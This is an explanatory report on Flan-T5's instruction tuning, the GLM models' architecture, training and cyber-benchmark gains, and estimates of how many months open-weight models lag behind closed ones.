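Most of the scores below come from *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a paper on Meta's own attempt at instruction tuning. Flan-T5's MMLU score comes from Meta's *LLaMA* (2023). *OPT-IML* gives nearly the same score, 54.9.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 11 billion | 25.9 | 29.5 |
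| Flan-T5 | 11 billion | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 55.1 | 37.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 62 billion | 59.6 | 47.5 |
| OPT-IML-Max | 175 billion | 47.1 | 35.7 |

Plain T5 does little better on MMLU than guessing (25%). Its unusual pre-training doesn't explain much of this, because the version adapted to ordinary text still scored only 27.5% when Tay and colleagues tested it without examples in the prompt. Nearly all of Flan-T5's improvement therefore came from instruction tuning.

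It is less clear what Flan-T5 learned from the tuning. MMLU covers subjects such as law and medicine, and Google's researchers had removed its questions from the training tasks. T5 probably had much of the knowledge already, and tuning made it usable. But the training tasks still included other multiple-choice exams, such as school science questions, so Flan-T5 had been trained on this type of test. Holding out a whole cluster of similar tasks, as Wei and colleagues did, would have prevented this.

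The comparison with PaLM 62B also favours Flan-T5, because only Flan-T5 had been instruction-tuned. After the same tuning, PaLM 62B scores higher on both tests. The result still mattered to people with little hardware, who could now match untuned PaLM 62B on these tests with a model less than a fifth as large.

OPT-IML-Max had many parameters and was tuned on many tasks, but it performed worse than Flan-T5. Meta made it by tuning OPT-175B on 1,991 tasks, and Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of the tasks in Meta's collection were also in Flan's. The weaker result may have come from OPT itself, which was pre-trained on 180 billion tokens compared with T5's trillion, or from how Meta wrote and mixed its prompts.

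### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Longpre and colleagues tested what each ingredient contributed by removing one at a time and tuning the 3-billion-parameter T5 again. The reasoning column shows the average score on five tests, mostly of arithmetic and common sense.

| Training mixture | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, with examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
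| Full mixture | 50.3 | 52.4 | 35.8 | 34.1 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 28.6 |
| Without balancing the sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 32.3 | 30.5 |
| Without input inversion | 41.7 | 41.2 | 32.2 | 23.5 |
| Without reasoning data | 47.5 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 24.6 |

Earlier projects had mostly trained models for one kind of prompt, either with examples (few-shot) or without (zero-shot). Longpre and colleagues expected a trade-off between the two, especially in a small model, but found that mixing them generally improved results on both. Making just 5% of the training prompts few-shot noticeably improved zero-shot results, and any share between 10% and 90% worked well. In the table, only zero-shot reasoning was slightly better without few-shot prompts in training.

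Balancing means deciding how often to draw from each source. The researchers left out one source at a time to see which omissions hurt performance most, then set the proportions partly by intuition. Judging by the table, balancing seems to have added five to seven points on MMLU. In a separate experiment, however, the chosen proportions beat an equal split by only 0.8 points (48.1 against 47.3), so an equal split may be nearly as good.

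Input inversion swaps question and answer, as in the last row of the pigeon table. When prompts had no examples, removing it left the score on familiar tasks at 73.8 but lowered the MMLU score more than any other change did. This is surprising because the three largest existing collections already contained inverted tasks, and the researchers had added inversions only for the dialogue, programming and reasoning data. They report a single score for each setting and no measure of variation between runs, so the exact ranking of the ingredients is uncertain.

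The whole recipe clearly beat its predecessors. T5 trained on the new mixture scored 50.3 on MMLU without examples in the prompt. The same model scored 46.1 when trained on T0's collection, 41.4 when trained on the original FLAN data and 35.6 when trained on Natural Instructions.

### A small model and a public recipe

Google released Flan-T5 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The weights of the smallest version take up about 160 MB at 16 bits per parameter. The largest version needs about 11 GB at eight bits, so it fits on one gaming card, whereas GLM-130B required four of the same type.

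In February 2023 Google also published the Flan Collection, which included the datasets, templates and methods. Longpre and Roberts (2023) noted in the announcement, *The Flan Collection*, that much of the data behind progress in instruction tuning had remained unreleased. Meta, for example, had published OPT-IML's weights but not its processed training data. Google's collection let anyone with a base model tune it in the same way.

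Other developers soon used the method on their own models. Meta briefly tuned its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on instructions, following Chung and colleagues, and its MMLU score rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) describes Tülu 2, a set of models that AI2 made from Meta's Llama 2. Tülu 2's training data included 50,000 ordinary Flan examples, 50,000 Flan examples with step-by-step reasoning, and conversations with chatbots.

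Google kept the tuned PaLM models closed but released Flan-UL2, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, larger than any Flan-T5. It averaged 49.1 on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, each tested with and without reasoning, against 47.6 for the largest Flan-T5. Flan-PaLM 62B was about three points ahead of Flan-UL2. The four scores Tay and colleagues list for Flan-PaLM 62B average 52.2, although they give the average as 49.9 and describe the two models as close.

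### What Flan tuning left out

Flan-T5 learned from fixed correct answers, while OpenAI was already training models on human preferences as well. Longpre and colleagues didn't use preference data because little of it was public and because they wanted to see how much instruction tuning alone could improve a model. It helped a fair amount, since people preferred Flan-PaLM's responses to plain PaLM's nearly 80% of the time, according to The Decoder.

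The tasks were also narrow. In *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2* (Tay, 2023), one of Flan's developers warned that the collection consists mainly of academic tasks with short answers. Training on such tasks does little to prepare a model for long conversations or writing reports.

The published recipe also doesn't include training to refuse harmful requests, so Flan-T5 had no refusals for a user to remove. Hugging Face's *Model Card for FLAN-T5 XXL* warns that the training data was not filtered for explicit content or assessed for bias, and that the model could produce similar material. It says developers should assess safety and fairness before using the model in an application. Flan-T5's modest abilities were the main limit on misuse, but the same recipe can make a much stronger base model follow instructions, including harmful ones.

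### What replaced it, and what Flan-T5 still does

Instruction tuning is now one of several training steps. AI2's *Tülu 3* (2024) describes a public recipe that starts with supervised training on instructions, then trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses, and ends with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a more recent version from the same institute, which trains the model on long reasoning traces, then on instructions that it answers without reasoning first, and then on preferences.

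Supervised tuning can take very little compute. *mSFT* (2026) estimates that all post-training took 0.32% to 0.52% of the compute for AI2's OLMo 2 models, and that supervised tuning took about 3% of this. That is between 0.01% and 0.02% of the total, less than a tenth of the share Google used to tune PaLM.

Flan's data has stayed in use longer than its method. Developers now often add mid-training, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as a stage between pre-training and post-training that uses a smaller, higher-quality data mixture. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Flan supplied 5 billion of the 100 billion tokens in that model's mid-training. Flan data is also used in post-training, where *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts 89,981 Flan examples among about 2.1 million.

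T5's encoder-decoder design has fared less well. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) notes that encoder-decoder models are now largely confined to the T5 family because most developers prefer decoder-only models for their efficiency and scalability. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) considers the encoder-decoder design still competitive for tasks where the output is a constrained rewrite of the input, such as summarizing, translating or correcting grammar.

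Flan-T5 is now used mainly as a starting point for narrow tools. Longpre and colleagues found that it learned a new task faster than plain T5 and usually ended up more accurate. *EXPLORE* (2026) trains the 248-million-parameter version to design analog circuits, and *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) uses two sizes in a competition on logical reasoning. *NL2Scratch* (2026) fine-tunes Flan-T5 to write programs in Scratch, a block-based language, alongside 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Qwen and Llama families. In August 2026, Hugging Face's page for the largest Flan-T5 showed 11,521 downloads in the previous month.

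## How did GLM become a model for coding and long tasks?

After GLM-130B, its developers built chatbots, and later models that write software and can work alone for hours. From ChatGLM-6B to GLM-5.2, total size grew 120-fold, and context length (the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can process at once) grew about 500-fold.

| Model | Released | Parameters in billions (active) | Context length | Licence |
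|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | March 2023 | 6.2 (all) | 2,000 | Custom |
| GLM-4-9B | June 2024 | 9 (all) | 128,000 | Custom |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 (32) | 128,000 | MIT |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 (40) | 200,000 | MIT |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 744 (40) | 1 million | MIT |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 744 (40) | 1 million | Custom |
| GLM-5.4 | November 2026 | about 750 | 1 million | No public weights by early December |

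### From chatbots to agents

ChatGLM-6B could hold a conversation in Chinese and English but could hardly write code. Tang and the rest of the GLM team report in a 2024 account of the model family that it scored zero on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. GLM-4-9B, released fifteen months after ChatGLM-6B, scored 70.1%. It was only about 50% larger, but it was trained on about ten trillion tokens, up from one trillion.

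ChatGLM3-6B, released in October 2023, could call functions, which means it could write a structured request, such as a web search, for other software to carry out. An agent is a model that does this in a loop, reading each result and choosing the next step. Zhipu AI sold access to GLM-4, the best model of the next generation, from January 2024, but published the weights of only the smaller GLM-4-9B.

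The company resumed publishing its flagship's weights with GLM-4.5. The developers wanted one model that could act as an agent, reason and write code, and *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes how they changed the training text for this purpose. In mid-training, they joined files from the same software project into one long text so that the model could learn how code in one file depends on code in another. They also added bug reports together with the changes that fixed them, and synthetic records of agents at work.

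Later GLM models mostly dropped the blank infilling that gave GLM its name. They predict text from left to right, as GPT does, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GLM (Zhipu AI)*. The GLM-4.5 team still used a version of infilling for code, training the model to fill in the middle of a program, which is useful when programmers edit an existing file.

### More parameters, less arithmetic per token

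GLM-130B used all of its parameters for every token. GLM-4.5 was the first GLM built as a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 160 small networks, the experts, and handle each token in three steps:

1. A router, which is a small calculation with its own learned weights, gives every expert a score for this token.
2. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token. One further expert processes every token.
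3. The layer combines their results and passes them on.

The router selects experts separately for each token in each layer. Without correction, it might send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others untrained. The training software therefore lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones.

GLM-5 has 256 experts per layer. It is nearly six times as large as GLM-130B, yet it uses less than a third as many parameters for each token. The rule of thumb for training compute, with active parameters only, gives

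6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion tokens ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Training GLM-5 took about 22 times as much compute as training GLM-130B. It would have taken almost 19 times as much as it did if every token had used all 744 billion parameters. All the parameters still have to be stored, and at 16 bits each they take up nearly 1,500 GB, compared with 260 GB for GLM-130B.

GLM-4.5 has 92 layers because deeper models reasoned better in the developers' experiments. They reduced the number to 80 in GLM-5, according to Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026). The experts sit on different processors, so tokens have to travel between processors in every layer, and fewer layers mean less traffic.

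### Why long texts are expensive, and what sparse attention saves

An agent repairing a large program reads dozens of files, runs tests and reads the error messages, and all of this accumulates in its context. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every token before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. GLM-5's training texts grew from 4,096 to 202,752 tokens:

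(202,752 ÷ 4,096)² ≈ 2,450

A text 50 times as long needs about 2,450 times as many comparisons, so the team did most of the training on short texts. It used 27 trillion tokens in texts of up to 4,000 tokens, then one trillion at a length of 32,000, 500 billion at 128,000 and finally 50 billion at 200,000, which means less than 0.2% of the training was at full length. The last stage also improved results on texts shorter than 128,000 tokens.

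To reduce the computation needed to process long texts, the team adopted a form of sparse attention from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models. A component called the indexer roughly scores each earlier token for its relevance to the current one. The model then runs the full attention calculation on only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. At the end of a 200,000-token text, that is about 1% of the earlier tokens.

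The total saving is much smaller than 99%, because the indexer still scores every earlier token. Z.ai's researchers estimate that sparse attention cuts the attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The indexer's share of the computation grows as texts get longer, and GLM-5.2 reduced it by using one indexer for four successive layers. According to Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, this cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context of one million tokens.

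The team added sparse attention to the finished base model rather than training a new one. They first trained the indexer briefly, then trained the whole model on another 20 billion tokens so that it could adapt. DeepSeek had used 944 billion tokens for the same change.

*GLM-5* describes the method as "lossless by construction", which is too strong, because if the indexer overlooks a relevant token, that layer's attention cannot use it. In the paper's own evaluation at 128,000 tokens, the sparse version beat the original on two tests and equalled it on a third, but fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different documents. A simpler alternative did far worse. Restricting half the layers of a smaller GLM to nearby tokens lowered its score on one long-text test from 75.3 to 44.9, even after further training.

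### The order of GLM-5's post-training

GLM-5 went through five steps after mid-training:

1. In supervised tuning, the model learned from examples of chat, reasoning, coding and tool use. Some examples show an agent making a mistake and then correcting it. The software excluded the mistake itself from the training signal, so the model learned only the correction.
2. Reinforcement learning for reasoning used problems in mathematics, science and programming, some of which called for tools.
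3. Reinforcement learning for agents used software repairs, command-line tasks and web searches.
4. Reinforcement learning for general use rewarded responses that were correct, natural and suited to the task. The team added answers by human experts because models trained only on model-written text tend to become wordy and formulaic.
5. Distillation restored abilities that had faded along the way.

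For the reasoning step, the model tried each problem 32 times, and a checker marked every attempt right (1) or wrong (0). The software then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 8 of the 32 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. Training makes the tokens in each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. If all 32 attempts succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the difficulty of the problems matters a lot. For mathematics and science, the team chose problems that the previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models could. The team gives OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro as examples of stronger models, so GLM-5's training relied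 on closed models at least for choosing problems.

Sparse attention caused an unexpected problem in training. Some versions of the software that selects the 2,048 tokens could select different ones from the same text on different runs. The model then generated an attempt using one selection and learned from it using another, and its performance collapsed within a few steps. A slower program that always makes the same selection for a given text fixed this.

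For the agent step, the team needed tasks that could be checked automatically. It collected real bug reports from thousands of software projects and built more than 10,000 environments in which an agent can edit and run the code. A repair is successful if it passes the tests that failed because of the bug and doesn't break those that already passed.

The distillation at the end uses saved versions of GLM-5 from the earlier stages as teachers, which makes it different from copying another company's model. Training for one goal can erode what the model learned for another. To repair this, the current model writes an answer, and for each token the software calculates

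log(teacher's probability ÷ current model's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.3, the result is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.1, the result is −1.10, and training makes the token less likely. *GLM-5* describes this distillation in its introduction as running throughout post-training, but its detailed account places it last.

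### Keeping the processors busy

Reinforcement learning for agents wastes processor time because attempts vary widely in length. Suppose four processors each run one attempt, and these take 10, 10, 20 and 60 minutes. If training has to wait for the slowest, the processors work for only 100 of the 240 available processor-minutes. They then sit idle again while the software updates the weights.

GLM-5's asynchronous system divides the processors into two groups. The first group generates attempts continuously. Once enough attempts have accumulated, the system sends them to the second group, which updates the weights and regularly copies the new weights back to the first. More than 1,000 attempts can run at the same time.

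The drawback is that the weights may change in the middle of a long attempt. The model then learns from actions that an older version took and the current one might not. To limit the damage, the software records which versions contributed to an attempt and discards it if the oldest is too far out of date. It also ignores individual tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them. The researchers accept the remaining error in exchange for faster training.

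GLM-5 was clearly better at coding than earlier GLM models, but still not reliable. It solved 77.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 73.8% for GLM-4.7 and 64.2% for GLM-4.5. In Z.ai's own test of building websites, 98% of GLM-5's projects ran, but only 33% to 39% met every requirement, depending on the programming tools. A second AI agent marked the projects by clicking through each site, and human experts agreed with it on 94% of a sample of 130 checks.

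Later versions could work on a task for longer. GLM-5.1 can spend up to eight hours on one task, according to *Z.ai’s GLM-5.1 evaluates interim results and may change its approach*. Z.ai says earlier models made quick gains with familiar techniques and then got stuck, even with more time. GLM-5.2 raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 62.0 to 81.0.

### GLM-5.3 and the effect of post-training alone

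GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August 2026, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so any difference between the two comes from post-training. The scores below are from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Harder command-line work | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Varied work as an agent | 23.8 | 28.5 |
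| CyberGym | Finding and verifying software flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | Turning flaws into working attacks | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Attacks completed, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, with the model at its highest reasoning effort. It also replaced some of the standard checks against cheating, which it said were rejecting valid solutions. But two outside results also show GLM-5.3 ahead of GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, rated GLM-5.3 at 1,769 on a test of professional tasks, up from 1,508 for GLM-5.2. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, a set of hard software projects.

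Z.ai attributes the gains to more environments, more varied tasks and more compute. Some of the new tasks resemble several days of work by a senior engineer, with access to computing clusters and internal documents. Because all three changed together, the comparison can't show which mattered most. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that copying the outputs of American models is not the main explanation, since copying outputs doesn't give a developer the environments or the infrastructure that runs them. His argument is persuasive for the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, though copied reasoning could still have helped.

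The largest surprise was in computer security. Z.ai writes that this ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training, and calls it "emergent". KrASIA reports that Z.ai did not train GLM-5.3 as a dedicated security model, but Bitdoze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an unofficial summary of the launch post, says that the training mix included finding vulnerabilities. Better scores on CyberGym are therefore unsurprising. The jump on ExploitBench is stronger evidence of emergence, because building an attack takes further steps once a flaw is known. Z.ai acknowledges that GLM-5.3 is still weaker at building attacks than at finding flaws.

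The model also found vulnerabilities outside the benchmarks. Z.ai counted 2,436 in 269 real software projects and rated 1,097 of them medium to high severity, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026). Z.ai withheld the weights for about two weeks for safety work before publishing them.

GLM-5.3 shows that an open-weight model's scores on release day are a poor guide to how capable further training can make it. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, when tests would have put its ExploitBench score at 24.4. Within about two months, further training of the same base model more than doubled that score. Few outsiders with the weights could repeat this quickly, because they would also need Z.ai's environments, skill and compute.

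### Running GLM on Chinese processors

Z.ai adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms: Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. Users in China can therefore run it without Nvidia's processors, as they could with GLM-130B. Chips that can run a model cannot necessarily train it.

The main example in *GLM-5* is a single Huawei Atlas server. To fit the model into its memory, the engineers stored the experts at four bits per parameter and most of the rest at eight. The experts hold most of the parameters, so the weights shrink to little more than a quarter of their 16-bit size. The engineers also merged many small operations into larger ones and had the processor calculate while it fetches data. They report that one Chinese server performs about as well as a cluster of two foreign GPUs and halves the cost of processing long texts. They don't name the foreign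 hardware, so the comparison is hard to judge.

### Free weights and paid hosting

Z.ai gives away model weights and makes money by selling a subscription for programmers, API access, and installations on customers' own machines. According to Interconnects, its annual recurring revenue has reportedly reached $1 billion, and the installations are a strong part of the business. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by late June they had risen by more than 2,000%.

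Free weights work as advertising for Z.ai, and few customers have the hardware to run a 744-billion-parameter model themselves. Those that do may pay Z.ai nothing. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that the financial company Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers. Cloud companies are a bigger threat to Z.ai's income, because a permissive licence lets them sell access to the same model.

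Z.ai had advertised GLM-5.2's MIT licence as free of regional limits. For GLM-5.3 it wrote its own licence, which requires hosting companies with more than $10 billion in revenue to pass a security review. The stated purpose is safety, but the requirement also gives Z.ai some leverage over its largest potential competitors. By early October Amazon's cloud service Bedrock was offering GLM-5.3 and sharing the income with Z.ai, according to a headline carried by 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).

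### GLM-5.4 and its missing weights

Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026, at first only for subscribers. The model can process images and uses a new design called a Loop Transformer. According to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化* (2026), it sends each token through 28 of its layers twice. This adds computation without adding parameters, which helps users with limited memory. If the model keeps GLM-5's 80 layers, each token now makes 108 layer passes, about a third more than before. Z.ai says the result matches models with two to three trillion parameters.

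The company admits that GLM-5.4 tends to reason for too long. In one early outside test it took 431 minutes, while a version of Google's Gemini 4 took 109.

On 2 December Z.ai opened GLM-5.4's programming interface at the previous model's prices, 8 yuan per million tokens read and 28 yuan per million written, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致*. The Spanish company Multiverse Computing (2026) began hosting the model the same day through an early-access programme for partners. China's national supercomputing network added it a day later, according to 赵 (2026) in *智谱GLM-5.4上线国家超算互联网*. There was still no sign of a public download. Z.ai has promised to publish the weights after finishing its safety work but has given no date. It kept a similar promise for GLM-5.3, though that one had a two-week deadline. The company has also announced that its next model will be significantly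 larger, and Xataka questions whether its weights will be released at all.

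## How far do open models trail closed ones?

In 2026 the best open-weight models have usually matched closed models three to seven months older. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model from 93 days earlier. The lag is longer in computer security. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of Epoch AI reached that figure in October for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on security tests.

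Two government institutes have measured the lag too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

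| Source | Date | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | 15 general benchmarks, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
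| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

### Points and months

One way to state the gap is to give the difference in points between the best open and closed models on the same date. The other is to give the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, can illustrate both. In Epoch AI's data for late April 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6 (released on 20 April), with 151.6 points, and the best closed model was GPT-5.5 Pro (released on 23 April), with 159.4.

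gap in points: 159.4 − 151.6 = 7.8

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's level on 18 November 2025, with 153.5 points. GPT-5.1, released five days before Gemini 3 Pro, scored 149.7, below Kimi K2.6.

lag in time: 18 November 2025 to 20 April 2026 = 153 days, or about 5 months

A new closed model widens the gap in points at once. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the closed record was 157.7 and the gap was 6.1 points. Three days later, GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap to 7.8. The lag in time didn't jump, because it is counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release date. It grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka gives Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag as 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and 93 days on 3 December.

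The lag measures the age of the closed models that open models can match now. Open models may take much more or less time to match today's best closed model.

### How many tests become one score

A single test can separate models only within a certain range. Weak models all fail a very hard test, and strong models all pass an easy one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gets around this by placing models and tasks on one scale. In the units of CAISI's charts, the formula is

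probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, or odds of 1 to 1. A 200-point advantage raises the odds to about 3.2 to 1, a 76% chance, and a 400-point advantage raises them to 10 to 1, a 91% chance. Chess ratings use the same formula.

The software estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty from a table of which models solved which tasks, so nobody has to decide in advance how hard a task is. It adjusts all the estimates together until the formula fits the results as closely as possible. A task that only strong models solve ends up with a high difficulty. CAISI fitted its general scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, and made a separate scale for cyber tasks.

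Evaluators don't have to run every model on every test. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the problems in one cyber benchmark, then used the fitted scale to estimate that it would score 32% on the whole set.

Epoch's index applies the same idea to scores on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Its units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150, so 8 points on this index are not comparable to 8 points on CAISI's.

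The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3, the top of which is close to GPT-5.5 Pro's score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a new Bayesian version of the index that gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. The probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 is 99%, but the probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 is only 72%.

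A single scale also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. A model that does well on exam questions but badly on long projects can get the same score as one that does the reverse.

### Why 8 points and 4 months need not match

Epoch AI estimates that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months. To measure the lag on each day, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

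These two figures seem to conflict. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gap of 8 points corresponds to

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Much of the difference arises because Epoch allows for uncertainty when measuring the lag in months but not when measuring the gap in points. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. A model could therefore count as level even if its best-estimate score was slightly lower. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the lag grew from four months to six.

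The frontier also moves in jumps. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Gemini 3 Pro raised the record from about 150 to 153.5 in a single day. Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 falls between those two scores, so about 1.9 points of its 7.8-point gap come from that one-day jump.

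This distorts the apparent pace. Between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, the record rose by 5.9 points in 156 days, or about 14 points a year. Dividing Kimi K2.6's whole 7.8-point gap by the same 156 days gives about 18 points a year.

### Public and private tests

The choice of tests matters more than the arithmetic. The table shows some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two closed models, in percent.

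| Test | Available to the public | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

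GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 differ by half a point on GPQA, which is well within the margin of error. GLM-5.2 is 19 points behind on PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI wrote and has not published. CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6, whereas Z.ai had placed it roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding.

A model's score on a public test can overstate its ability if the questions end up in its training text, or if the developer trains it on tasks that closely resemble the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn about the second problem in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they selected, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

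But GPQA and PortBench differ in more than secrecy. Strong models all score above 90% on GPQA, so it can barely separate them, and PortBench requires much longer work. GLM-5.2 also trails Opus 4.8 by about 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public.

A broader comparison covers 17 benchmarks, eight with private questions and nine with public ones. It sets score levels on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first reaches a level to when an open-weight model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 reached them on 20 January 2025, so each level counts as a lag of 4.3 months. In 2026 the lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on the private ones, so if the private figure is right, the public benchmarks understate the lag by nearly half.

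There are several reasons to doubt the exact size of this difference:

- To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run open-weight models through hosting companies that promise not to store data. Some of these companies run the models with subtle faults, which lowers the scores.
- Some of the private tests were not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and evaluators have sent the questions of the ARC-AGI puzzles to closed models through the companies' own interfaces. Either could inflate the closed scores.
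- The private tests lean towards reasoning, so the comparison partly reflects what they test.
- Evaluators tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a level early by luck.

Faulty hosting can't explain the whole gap, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled and still found the model far behind on PortBench. Epoch AI also accepts that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and gives this as a reason its four-month estimate may be too low. The evidence that public tests understate the gap is good, but "nearly half" is a rough estimate.

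Unusual tests also tend to show a longer lag. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, a task few developers are likely to have trained their models for.

### Short cyber tasks and long attacks

AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

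The second test used simulated computer networks. In one, "The Last Ones", an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading cyber models of its time.

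By then closed models had gone much further. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

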